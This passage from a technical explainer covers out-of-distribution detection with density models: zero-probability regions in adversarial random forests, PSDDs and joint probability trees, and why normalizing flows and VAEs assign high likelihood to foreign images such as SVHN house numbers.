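"Local" looks best for detection here, but it tightens only the limits that are infinite. If a tree splits the temperature at 22.5 °C instead of splitting on the season, its leaves run from 18 to 22.5 °C and from 22.5 to 27 °C, which covers the gap between 21 and 24 °C. Because the forest is a mixture, one such tree among a hundred is enough to give temperatures in the gap a nonzero probability. Joint probability trees instead learn the limits of every leaf distribution from the data in that leaf.

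Two other parameters of arf are meant to remove zeros. The parameter *epsilon* widens the finite limits. In the source code of arf's *Forests for Density Estimation*, half of the extra width goes on each side, so an epsilon of 0.1 stretches the global range from 18–27 °C to 17.55–27.45 °C. A normal reading of 27.3 °C would then no longer get a probability of zero. The parameter *alpha* adds a small count to every category that the splits allow. In the iris example, a leaf with three flowers, all of the species virginica, gives the other two species probability zero. With an alpha of 0.1, each of them gets 0.1/3.3, or about 3%. Both parameters are 0 by default. The package offers them because zeros make it harder to score test data. An engineer using zeros as alarms would leave alpha at 0 and treat epsilon as a safety margin.

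Watson and colleagues prove that their density estimate converges to the true density as the training set grows, but they assume that the true density stays above some positive constant throughout a bounded box. This assumption rules out gaps in the data, so the theorem does not guarantee that the forest will find a gap, which is where a zero would be most useful to a detector.

### Logical constraints

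Sometimes an engineer knows in advance which inputs are impossible. *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014) shows how to build a circuit over yes-or-no variables from a logical formula that describes the possible states. It proves that the resulting circuit, called a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), gives a state a probability of exactly zero if and only if the state violates the formula. The data determine the probabilities of the possible states but can't change which states are possible.

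*Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck) gives an example with three variables: rain, sun and rainbow. A rainbow appears exactly when there is both rain and sun. It rains with probability 0.2, and the sun shines with probability 0.1 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't.

The root is a sum node with two branches. The first, with weight 0.2, multiplies "rain" by a smaller sum node, which gives weight 0.1 to "sun and rainbow" and 0.9 to "no sun and no rainbow". The second, with weight 0.8, multiplies "no rain" by "no rainbow" and by a leaf that gives the sun probability 0.7. Replacing products with AND and sums with OR gives the formula for the support:

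(rain AND ((sun AND rainbow) OR (no sun AND no rainbow))) OR (no rain AND no rainbow).

The formula omits the sun leaf in the second branch because that leaf allows both values. Four of the eight states satisfy the formula.

| Rain | Sun | Rainbow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| yes | no | no | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| no | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| no | no | no | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |

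The other four states have probability zero. One of them is rain and sun without a rainbow, which people may have seen during a sunny shower. A detector built on this circuit would reject that observation, however often it occurred, because the formula wrongly excludes it.

If the formula is right, it prevents a different kind of false alarm, in which a detector rejects a valid input because it was missing from the training data. Kisa and colleagues describe a department with four courses, whose prerequisites allow 9 of the 16 possible combinations. One allowed combination does not appear among the choices of 100 students. A table of observed frequencies would give it probability zero, and a detector using that table would reject the first student to choose it. The PSDD gives it a probability of 0.6%, because it uses the other students' choices to estimate the probabilities of separate decisions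 and multiplies them.

Learning can also preserve the constraints. Liang and colleagues improve a PSDD's fit by repeatedly splitting or copying parts of the circuit, and prove that neither operation changes the root's support.

The main drawback is the size of the circuit. Leland and Choi prove that it is NP-hard to approximate arbitrary distributions with models that compute marginals tractably, even if a total variation distance of up to 1/4 is allowed. Their proof uses distributions that are uniform over the states satisfying a formula. If a compact circuit for such a distribution were always easy to find, we could compute a single marginal to check whether any given formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem. PSDDs also can't represent a temperature directly, so the engineer would have to convert it into yes-or-no variables such as "above 27 °C".

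### Conditioning on impossible evidence

A conditional density is a ratio with the density of the evidence in the denominator, so it is undefined when that density is zero. The event "exactly 22 °C" has probability zero under any continuous distribution, but its *density* can be positive, and the conditional density is then defined.

The greenhouse circuit with Gaussian temperatures shows why we can't fill in the missing value by giving the impossible event a small probability and then shrinking that probability to zero. Suppose the engineer wants the mean temperature given "heater on, vent open", which the interlock forbids.

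- If the heater leaf under the heater-off product gives a tiny probability ε to "on", only that product is positive, and the conditional mean is 24 °C.
- If the vent leaf under the heater-on product gives ε to "open" instead, the conditional mean is 20 °C.

Both answers stay the same however small ε becomes. The two changes correspond to different faults, perhaps a false signal from the heater and a broken interlock, and the original circuit contains no information about which is more likely.

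The undefined ratio can be used to detect impossible inputs without extra computation. Suppose the engineer uses a circuit to predict the right heating level from the sensor readings. The circuit already computes p(readings) as the denominator of the conditional distribution, so if this is zero, the software can report that the readings are impossible under the model instead of returning a heating level. An ordinary decision tree has no such check, because every input falls into some cell and gets that cell's prediction. Correia and colleagues' proof that a generative decision tree can reproduce the original tree's predictions therefore applies only where p(x) > 0.

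Software can hide a zero probability. When no leaf is compatible with the evidence, arf's *cforde* (2025) by default forces sampling from a random leaf, with an optional warning. A user who wants the output to show the zero probability has to choose the alternative setting, which returns a missing value.

Underflow can also make a computed probability zero. arf's *Package Vignette* conditions on the species setosa and computes the log-likelihood of every flower in the iris dataset, including those of other species. The plotting software drops three rows because their values are not finite. Their likelihoods could be true zeros, if those flowers lie outside every leaf that allows setosa, or densities too small for the computer to represent. The membership pass would distinguish these cases.

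## How does a joint probability tree learn where data can lie?

A *joint probability tree* (JPT) is a decision tree that models the joint distribution of all its variables instead of predicting one of them. Each leaf stores its share of the training data and one distribution per variable. For a numeric variable, that distribution stops at the smallest and largest values in the leaf, so the learned support is a collection of boxes around the training data.

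*Joint Probability Trees* (Nyga, Picklum and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method. According to probabilistic-model's *Learning Multivariate Model Free Distributions*, it began in 2020, when Daniel Nyga asked what happens to a decision tree when features are missing. An input with missing features can belong to several leaves, so the tree has to combine their predictions. Nyga weighted each leaf by how common it was in the training data and how probable the known features were within it. This required a distribution for every variable in every leaf. Gaussians extend to infinity, but the leaves cover finite regions, so Nyga developed a distribution with bounded support.

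Parts of the idea are older. *Interpolating Conditional Density Trees* (2013) describes joint density trees, which are learned like ordinary decision trees except that the algorithm treats the target and the other variables alike. Correia and colleagues' generative decision trees are also deterministic and can be just as shallow as JPTs, although Nyga and colleagues believe that JPTs are the only shallow deterministic probabilistic circuits. For detection, the more important difference is how a JPT's leaves get their limits.

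### A density built from leaves

If λ stands for a leaf and P(λ) for its share of the training data, the density of an input x is

p(x) = Σ P(λ) × p(x₁ | λ) × p(x₂ | λ) × … × p(xₙ | λ),

where the sum runs over all leaves. This is a circuit with one sum node over a product node for each leaf. Within a leaf the variables are independent, so any dependence between them has to come from differences between leaves.

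Suppose a tree has two leaves, each with weight 0.5. In leaf A, X is uniform on [0, 2] and Y is uniform on [0, 1]. In leaf B, X is uniform on [6, 8] and Y is uniform on [4, 6]. Leaf A has an area of 2, so the density inside it is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Leaf B has an area of 4, so its density is 0.125. The table compares this tree with a mixture of two Gaussians that have the same means and variances as the leaves.

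| Point (X, Y) | Position | Tree | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | Center of A | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| (7, 5) | Center of B | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| (4, 2) | Between the leaves | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| (1, 5) | X from A, Y from B | 0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| (2.05, 0.5) | Just outside A | 0 | 0.09 |

Both coordinates of (1, 5) occur in the training data, but never together. Leaf A assigns zero density to Y = 5 and leaf B assigns zero density to X = 1, so both products are zero.

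The Gaussian mixture can also reject (4, 2) and (1, 5). Its lowest density inside the two boxes is about 0.012, at the corners of B, so a threshold of 0.001 rejects both points without any false alarms. But (2.05, 0.5) has a higher density than those corners, so if the tree describes the data correctly, a threshold high enough to reject this point would also reject about a third of in-distribution inputs. If X can actually reach 2.1 and the training data happened to stop at 2, the tree rejects the point incorrectly.

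For a complete input, at most one leaf has a positive density, and the tree's questions lead straight to it. With incomplete evidence, several leaves may be compatible. The tree then answers a query in three steps:

1. Multiply each leaf's weight by the probabilities that the leaf gives to the known values or ranges.
2. Divide the results by their total, which gives the probability of each leaf given the evidence.
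3. Average the leaves' answers using these probabilities.

For example, suppose an engineer knows only that Y is between 0.5 and 4.5. Leaf A gives this range a probability of 0.5 and leaf B gives it 0.25. Multiplying these by the weights and dividing by the total gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. The mean of X is 1 in A and 7 in B, so the expected value of X is 3.

An X of 3 lies in the gap between the leaves, where the density is zero, so filling in a missing feature with its expected value can cause a false alarm.

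Nyga and colleagues note that query time grows linearly with the number of leaves. The algorithm can also skip any branch whose conditions rule out the evidence. If no leaf is compatible with the evidence, their software library, pyjpt, raises an "Unsatisfiability" error. According to the library's *Changelog*, some impossible evidence about integer variables triggered an unrelated error before version 1.3.2, so a program written to catch "Unsatisfiability" would have missed those cases.

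### How the algorithm chooses its splits

An ordinary decision tree chooses splits that make one target variable easier to predict. A JPT in its default, *generative* mode treats every variable as both a feature and a target. At each node, the learning algorithm tries the possible splits on every variable and keeps the one that most reduces *impurity*, a measure of how mixed the data are. It then repeats this on each side of the split.

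For a numeric variable, the impurity is the mean squared error around the mean, which is the variance. For a categorical variable, it is the *entropy*, −Σ p log p, which is zero if only one category occurs and highest if all are equally common. These are on incompatible scales, since the variance of a temperature is in squared degrees and its size depends on the units. Nyga and colleagues therefore divide the entropy by the highest value it could have, and express the change in squared error as a percentage reduction. With S categorical (or "symbolic") variables and M numeric ones, the score is

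I = (1/S²) Σ (entropy terms) + (1/M²) Σ (squared-error terms).

The published formula uses the relative entropy itself for the first sum. Nyga and colleagues call the score an improvement, so the example below uses the *reduction* in relative entropy.

Temperature readings from the greenhouse circuit with Gaussian temperature leaves have an overall variance of 4.84. Splitting them on the heater lowers the variance to 1 on each side, a reduction of 79%.

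| Split on | Entropy reduction, heater | Entropy reduction, vent | Squared-error reduction, temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Vent | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.05 |

The algorithm selects the heater over the vent, mainly because the heater explains more of the temperature. The version in probabilistic-model replaces entropy with the *Gini impurity*, 1 − Σ p², and uses the plain variance, so the units matter again. Converting the log to Fahrenheit would multiply the temperature's variance by 3.24 and give temperature more influence over the splits, unless the user scales the data first.

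Splitting stops when no split reduces the impurity or when the tree reaches a limit set by the user. The most important limit is the minimum number of training samples in a leaf. Joint Probability Trees' *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends starting with a minimum of 1% to 5% of the training set.

This limit usually determines the size of the tree, because impurity is easy to reduce. Splitting a uniform variable's range in half lowers its variance by 75% within each half, even if the variable is independent of everything else. Nyga and colleagues' score includes the variable being split, so it counts this split as an improvement. Version 1.1.0 of pyjpt added an option to stop splitting once no pair of variables in the region shows a significant dependence. It measures dependence with Chatterjee's xi, a coefficient of how closely one variable is a function of another.

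That option addresses a weakness in the original method, which assumes that variables are independent within a leaf. The splitting score measures the spread of each variable, not the dependence between variables, so a leaf can still contain strongly dependent variables when splitting stops. This undermines the argument by Nyga and colleagues that the assumption is justified because the splits minimize the mutual information between variables.

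For the two thermometers that always agree, the size of the support depends on the number of leaves. If each leaf needs at least 5% of the data, the tree has at most 20 leaves, so its support covers at least about 5% of the square. A minimum of 1% would allow up to 100 leaves and could reduce the support to 1% of the square.

### CDF-Learn

Once the splits are fixed, the algorithm has to fit a distribution to each variable in each leaf. For categories it uses the observed frequencies, so a category that never occurs in the leaf gets probability zero. For numeric variables, Nyga and colleagues fit the *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), F(x), which is the probability of a value at or below x. Their algorithm, CDF-Learn, approximates it with straight lines:

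1. Sort the N values and pair the i-th value with its quantile, i/N.
2. Draw a straight line from the first of these points to the last. If the mean squared error of the line is below a tolerance ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the data point at which bending the line gives the smallest error. This point is a *hinge*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side of the hinge.
5. Join the first point, the hinges and the last point with straight lines.

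For the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, the quantiles are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. A line from (1, 1/6) to (9, 1) has a mean squared error of 0.0094, which is above the threshold ε = 0.005. The best hinge is at 4. The line from 1 to 4 fits perfectly, and the line from 4 to 9 has an error of about 0.0004, so the algorithm stops.

The density is the slope of the CDF, so it is constant along each line. Here it is 0.167 between 1 and 4, and 0.067 between 4 and 9. Below 1 and above 9 the CDF is flat, so the density is zero.

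These two pieces contain 5/6 of the probability. The rest is at the smallest value, where the CDF jumps from 0 to 1/6. With 1,000 values, the jump would be only 1/1,000.

No values fall between 4 and 7, but the density there is still positive, whatever the value of ε. Even with ε = 0, when the line passes through every point, the CDF rises by 1/N from one distinct value to the next. The density in a gap of width g is then 1/(N × g), which is small if there are many values but never zero. For example, if a leaf contains 1,000 greenhouse readings, some from 18 to 21 °C and the rest from 24 to 27 °C, the density in the 3 °C gap is about 0.0003. A threshold could reject a reading of 22.5 °C, but the zero rule would accept it.

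The tolerance ε therefore affects the density inside a leaf but not the leaf's support. It also controls how closely the curve follows the sample. Nyga and colleagues draw a sample from a mixture of three Gaussians. Its log-likelihood is −640 under the true distribution, −686 under the CDF-Learn fit with ε = 0.05, and −624 under the fit with ε = 0.01. They present this as evidence that the method is competitive, but a curve that gives the sample a higher likelihood than the true distribution does has probably fitted some of the sample's random variation.

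### The Nyga distribution and its endpoints

Current software no longer uses CDF-Learn in its original form. *Learning univariate, model-free and deterministic distributions*, from the probabilistic-model library, explains that fitting by squared error can go wrong if the distribution has jumps or missing parts. The library instead uses the *Nyga distribution*, a mixture of uniform pieces that don't overlap.

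The fitting starts with one uniform piece from the smallest value to the largest. It tries a cut halfway between each pair of neighboring values and keeps the one that gives the data the highest likelihood, which is the product of their densities. It then repeats this within each new piece. By default, a cut must improve the likelihood by at least 1%, and each piece must contain at least two values, according to probabilistic-model's *probabilistic_model.learning.nyga_distribution*.

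For the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, a single piece from 1 to 9 has a density of 1/8 and a log-likelihood of −12.48. The best cut, at 3.5, gives a density of 0.2 below it and 0.09 above it. This raises the log-likelihood to −12.02, which makes the likelihood 58% higher. Neighboring pieces always meet at the cut, so the Nyga distribution can't leave a gap either. If each piece ended at its own last value, there would be a gap at every cut, including cuts through dense data, and the detector would reject many ordinary readings.

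pyjpt went a different way. Since version 1.3.0, it has started from the complete set of points and removed the ones that matter least, using a method adapted from a technique for simplifying lines on maps. Joint Probability Trees guarantees that the fitted CDF stays within ε of every data point. The fitted probability of an interval between two data points can then differ from the observed share by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01, as much as 2% of a leaf's probability could end up in an empty gap, in addition to the 1/N that CDF-Learn already puts there.

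The endpoints can also cause errors. probabilistic-model's *probabilistic_model.distributions.uniform* defines a uniform piece on the half-open interval [lower, upper), which excludes the upper limit. Taken literally, this gives the largest training value in a leaf a density of zero. If the thermometer rounds to the nearest 0.1 °C and the maximum is 27.0 °C, many later readings could be exactly 27.0 °C, and the detector would reject all of them. The problem would hardly matter with unlimited precision, because a new reading would almost never equal the old maximum. An engineer can test for it by scoring the training data, where every reading should have a positive density.

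### Which gaps become zeros

Neither fitting method leaves a gap inside a leaf, so any zeros between clusters have to come from the tree's splits. Suppose we train a tree on 1,000 samples from the two-leaf example, half from each box, and require each leaf to hold at least 90% of them. The tree can't split, so its single leaf has to cover X from 0 to 8 and Y from 0 to 6.

If the fitted curves follow the data closely, this leaf gives (1, 5) a density of about 0.06, the same as it gives (7, 5), a typical training point. This happens because X = 1 and Y = 5 are both common, and the leaf does not record which values occurred together. The density at (4, 2) is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, because both coordinates are in gaps.

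With a lower minimum, the tree can split at X = 4, and both densities become zero. The split also tightens the limits on Y, to [0, 1] on the left and [4, 6] on the right, even though the tree doesn't split on Y. The regions on either side of X = 4 cover the whole plane, but each region's distribution is limited to the range of its training data.

An adversarial random forest with arf's "local" setting can't exclude the gap in the greenhouse temperatures if a tree splits them at 22.5 °C. A JPT with the same split excludes the gap because its leaves run from 18 to 21 °C and from 24 to 27 °C.

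Splitting a leaf can only shrink the support, because the values on each side of the split lie within the old range. Smaller leaves therefore reject more OOD inputs, but also more in-distribution ones.

A joint probability tree can give zero density to a point inside the *convex hull* of the training data, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For example, the point (4, 2) is inside the convex hull of the two boxes but has density zero. The tree can also give positive density to points outside the hull. If the data in a leaf lie along a diagonal, this happens in the empty corners of the leaf's box. Nyga and colleagues are therefore not quite right to attribute zero likelihoods to test samples lying outside the convex hull.

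The tree can miss a gap in the data if the cluster on one side of it is too small. Suppose the grower's log has 1,000 readings, including 20 at around 35 °C from a heatwave and none between 27 and 35 °C. If a leaf needs at least 50 readings, the 20 hot ones must share a leaf with cooler ones, and that leaf accepts everything in between. A single faulty reading of 61 °C would do more damage because it would extend one leaf's range to 61 °C, so it's important to remove faulty readings before training.

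Filling in missing training values can have a similar effect. pyjpt can't train on incomplete rows, so the user has to drop them or guess the missing values. If the engineer replaces every missing temperature with the average, 22.5 °C, the log contains readings in the middle of the gap, and the tree may treat such temperatures as normal. Dropping the rows avoids this.

If the goal is detection, the tree should also learn in generative mode. *Joint Probability Trees* describes a discriminative mode in its introduction, which chooses splits only by the impurity of selected target variables. A tree that predicts the heating level might then never split on humidity, so a gap in the humidity readings could remain inside the support.

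### Experiments and uses in robotics

Nyga and colleagues tested how well JPTs represent and predict data. In one experiment, a tree jointly models the digit label and the 64 pixels of 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits. They call the dataset MNIST, but MNIST images are 28 × 28, and the leaf sizes imply only 1,797 images. With at least 100 images per leaf, the tree has 14 leaves, and each of the ten digits is the most probable label in at least one. The average image in each leaf looks roughly like that leaf's most probable digit.

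The tree also shows how strict a bounded support can be for images. In one leaf of 161 images, the average value of the top-left pixel rounds to 0.00. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a value of 1 in even one image would have raised the average to 0.006, which rounds to 0.01. The pixel must therefore be blank in all 161 images, and a distribution fitted to them has no width. This leaf would assign zero density to an otherwise perfect digit with a faint speck in that corner.

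Another experiment uses ten million airline flights, described by four numeric and three categorical variables. Nyga and colleagues compare one JPT with seven standard decision trees, each trained to predict a single variable. The JPT is more accurate for three of the numeric variables. For example, its average error for the flight distance is 293, compared with 397 for the specialized tree. It is less accurate for the other four. For the origin airport, its F-score, a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1, is 0.064, compared with 0.097 for the specialized tree. Nyga and colleagues describe the performance as comparable on all seven variables, which is generous for the airports. But the experiment shows that the method can handle a large dataset with both numeric and categorical variables.

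None of these experiments tests OOD detection, though an appendix reports how many ordinary test samples get a likelihood of zero. A detection test would also need OOD inputs, such as letters given to the tree trained on digits.

Researchers at the University of Bremen, where JPTs originated, also apply them to robots. The Virtual Research Building's *Advanced Probabilistic Modeling and Analysis Laboratory* describes learning JPTs from the logs of robot experiments to evaluate the results and let robots learn from the recorded experience. *Probabilistic Action Prospection based on Experiences* (Picklum, 2024), a Bremen dissertation, addresses the related problem of how robots can use experience to look ahead to the actions they might take.

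A tree learned from such logs could also act as an out-of-distribution detector. Suppose a robot has only grasped cups between 40 and 80 cm away. The tree would give a planned grasp at 110 cm a density of zero, and the software could stop the robot before it moved. The zero would mean that the log contains no comparable attempt, but it wouldn't be evidence that the grasp would fail. If the log also included failed attempts at 110 cm, the density there would be positive, and the software would have to query the probability of success separately.

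## Why do models with density everywhere mistake foreign inputs for familiar ones?

A joint probability tree gives density zero to most of the input space because each leaf distribution stops at the edge of its data. Gaussian mixtures, normalizing flows and variational autoencoders are more widely used, and in their usual forms they give every input a positive density. An engineer could still reject inputs below a density threshold if OOD inputs always had lower densities than familiar ones. But these models sometimes give OOD inputs a higher density than their own training data, so a threshold can accept OOD inputs and reject familiar ones.

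### Full support by construction

A Gaussian mixture has full support, like any other circuit with only Gaussian leaves.

A variational autoencoder with a Gaussian decoder is also a mixture, but with infinitely many components. Its neural network turns each setting z of the hidden variables into a Gaussian over the data with mean μ(z), so the density is

p(x) = ∫ p(z) N(x; μ(z), σ²) dz.

Training can move the means around, but it can't make this integral zero anywhere.

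If a normalizing flow maps the base point z to the input x through a smooth function f, its log-density is

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) − log |det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the last term corrects for stretched volume. If the base is Gaussian and f covers the whole data space, every x comes from some z with positive base density. The stretching is finite, so p(x) is positive too.

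Flows also assign density to gaps between clusters. Suppose half of the greenhouse temperatures lie between 18 and 21 °C and the other half between 24 and 27 °C. A flow on one variable is a continuous, increasing function, so it can't jump from 21 to 24 and must map some interval of z onto the gap. If that interval runs from −0.01 to 0.01, it contains 0.8% of the base probability, and the density in the gap is about 0.0027 per °C, compared with about 0.17 inside the clusters. A steeper function would lower the density in this *bridge*, but it would also amplify rounding errors, and no finite slope brings the density to zero.

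The same thing happens with more variables. Some ball around the center of the base distribution contains 99% of its probability. The flow is continuous, so it maps this ball to a single connected region. If two separate clusters each hold more than 1% of the flow's probability, that region reaches into both and must cross the space between them.

Full support can also make a classifier assign a label with near certainty to an input that none of its classes would plausibly produce. Suppose two equally likely classes have the distributions N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), and the input is x = 20. The log-odds in favor of the second class are (20² − 18²)/2 = 38, so the model favors that class with odds of e³⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1, because its mean is 18 standard deviations away instead of 20. The total density at x, about 9 × 10⁻⁷², is low enough to show that the input is unusual, but it cancels when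 the classifier computes the odds. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the true probability of a label given an input is only defined inside the support of the input distribution. If we cut both classes off at four standard deviations, the odds at x = 20 become 0/0, which is undefined.

### House numbers and photographs

In this example a density threshold would still have worked. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found cases where such a threshold fails badly. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs of animals and vehicles. Then they computed the model's densities for new CIFAR-10 images and for images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

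The results are in *bits per dimension*, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher densities. The CIFAR-10 test images average 3.464 and the SVHN images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gives a typical image of a house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical photograph from the dataset it was trained on.

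The result also holds for other datasets and models. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST's clothing images gives higher densities to the handwritten digits of MNIST. The same happens with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and the densities were in the wrong order throughout training. But a flow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower densities, so the effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on.

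Nalisnick and colleagues also analyzed a simplified flow that stretches volume by the same amount everywhere. They approximated its log-density near the average image with a quadratic and assumed that the two datasets have the same mean. Under these assumptions, the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher average density, whatever parameters the flow has learned. SVHN has a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 in all three color channels and nearly the same mean, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They confirmed the prediction by turning images gray, which reduced the variance and raised the densities of both datasets.

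### High density, low probability

A model doesn't need to be wrong for this to happen. Suppose 100 features are independent standard Gaussians and the model knows this exactly. Its log-density, in natural-log units (*nats*), is

log p(x) = −91.9 − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. At the origin it equals −91.9. For a random draw, each squared feature averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 100 and the log-density averages −141.9, with a standard deviation of about 7. The origin is therefore about 50 nats above a typical draw, which makes its density e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as high.

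Yet the model almost never generates a point near the origin. Samples typically lie about 10 units away, and the chance of one falling within 5 units is about 10⁻¹⁵. The density is highest at the origin, but in 100 dimensions volume grows so fast with distance that nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell. This shell is the *typical set*, the region where −log p(x) is close to its average. That average is the *entropy* of the distribution, here 141.9 nats.

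Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the same mismatch explains the image results. House numbers would then be like points near the origin, which have high density but lie outside the typical set.

Bounded support doesn't remove this problem. If we cut off every feature at four standard deviations, the origin is still inside the support and still has the highest density.

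Researchers disagree about whether this happens with images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a rival explanation, which attributes the failures to errors in the models' estimates. The answer depends largely on whether the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs gives any density to house numbers. If it doesn't, a perfect model would give them zero density, so the high densities that actual models give them must be errors.

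### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined how flows transform images to find the source of that mistake. The flows they studied consist of *coupling layers*. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and feeds them to a neural network, which outputs a shift t and a scale s for each remaining pixel. The layer then replaces each remaining pixel's value x with (x + t) × eˢ.

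A large s raises the density through the volume term, but it also magnifies x + t, and a large result has a low density under the Gaussian base. A large s therefore raises the density overall only if x + t is close to zero, which means that −t must predict the pixel well. As a result, the flow gives a high density to any image whose pixels it can predict from other pixels.

In many layers, the known and unknown pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every unknown pixel has known neighbors. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors in almost any picture. A flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on images of clothing easily predicted the pixels of handwritten digits.

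They tested this explanation by adding a narrow bottleneck to the network inside each layer of the flow, so that it could no longer copy local detail. With this change, a flow trained on clothing gave digits lower densities than clothing. This only partly fixed the problem, because a flow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, still gave house numbers slightly higher densities than faces.

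The researchers improved detection more by replacing each image with 1,792 features from a network already trained to recognize objects. The AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.06 to 0.73, and most other pairs came close to 1. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the original failure. On two tables of particle-physics measurements, with the flow trained on one class and the other treated as OOD, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. The flow usually ranked inputs from the two classes in the right order but still made many errors. The greenhouse log is more like these tables than like photographs, so the image results may understate how well flows work on sensor data.

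Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training objective alone doesn't determine how much density a model assigns to OOD points. For any bounded density and any finite set of OOD points, there is another density that matches the first at every training point and is arbitrarily high at the OOD points. It can be constructed by keeping the original density in tiny balls around the training points and moving the rest of the probability into tiny balls around the OOD points. Maximum likelihood gives both densities the same score, so the choice between them depends on the form of the model. The proof also holds for circuits. The zeros of a joint probability tree come from limits set by its learning algorithm, and likelihood alone would not have required them.

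### Simple images and thin regions

If flows assign higher likelihood to images with predictable pixels, simple images should score highest. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested this by losslessly compressing each image and using the file size as a measure of complexity. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for two kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10, each tested with three compression formats.

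They also ran a controlled test in which they averaged the pixels of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color. The log-likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Ranking images by file size detects foreign ones about as badly as ranking them by the flow's density. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.077 for file size and 0.083 for density.

These models never generate house numbers, even though they assign them such high densities. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) argues that this is because probability is density times volume, and simple images occupy very little volume. It describes this using the *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which you can move from a point without leaving the region where the model concentrates its probability.

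Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component is shaped like a pancake, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The other has a tiny weight and is shaped like a needle, wide in one direction and thin in two. If the wide directions have standard deviation 1, the thin ones 10⁻⁸, and the needle a weight of one in a million, then the needle's extra thin direction multiplies its density by 10⁸ and its weight divides it by 10⁶. Its center therefore has about 100 times the density of the pancake's center, though only one sample in a million comes from the needle. On this account, the model fits the training distribution well almost everywhere, and its errors lie only in regions so thin that sampling almost never reveals them.

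Kamkari and colleagues build a detector from this idea. It rejects an input if the density is low, or if the density is high but the local dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions that the flow doesn't compress to nearly zero width. Plotting density against dimension separates clothing from digits, which overlap on each measure alone.

### Likelihood ratios

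Another fix corrects for how easy an image is to model in general. Serrà and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Ren and colleagues that trains a second, "background" model on randomly corrupted copies of the data and scores each input by the ratio of the two models' densities. The method works only if both models capture the background equally well, so that it cancels in the ratio and leaves what is specific to the training data. It also has two settings to tune.

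Serrà and colleagues use a compressor in place of the second model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score counts as OOD. Suppose a photograph costs 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 bits in the compressed file, while a house number costs 2.4 and 1.9. The model beats the compressor on the photograph, which gets a score of −1, and loses on the house number, which gets 0.5. With this correction the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 for faces.

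The choice of compressor can matter a lot. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC is 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than chance. Someone without OOD examples could not know which compressor to use.

The corrections can also make a working detector worse. Kamkari and colleagues compared several scores on a single flow for each training set. The table gives their AUROCs for two hard pairs of training and test sets, then two easy ones.

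| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | CIFAR-10, faces as OOD | SVHN, CIFAR-10 as OOD | SVHN, faces as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Compression-corrected | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Ratio to background model | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Density and local dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

A flow trained on house numbers separates them from faces almost perfectly by likelihood, but the likelihood ratio against a background model reverses the order, so faces score as more familiar than house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that such fixes are overfitted to the well-known hard cases, since researchers often leave the easy ones out. Ren and colleagues had reported 0.912 for the ratio on SVHN against CIFAR-10, so its performance also seems to depend heavily on the models used to compute it.

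The last row of the table somewhat overstates how well the combined rule performs. The rule has two thresholds, and its curve uses the best pair for each false-alarm rate, which can only be found with OOD data. Setting the dimension threshold to zero gives the ordinary density rule, so this way of scoring can never rank the combined rule below plain density. Even so, the scoring alone can't explain an improvement from 0.063 to 0.936.

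### Typicality tests

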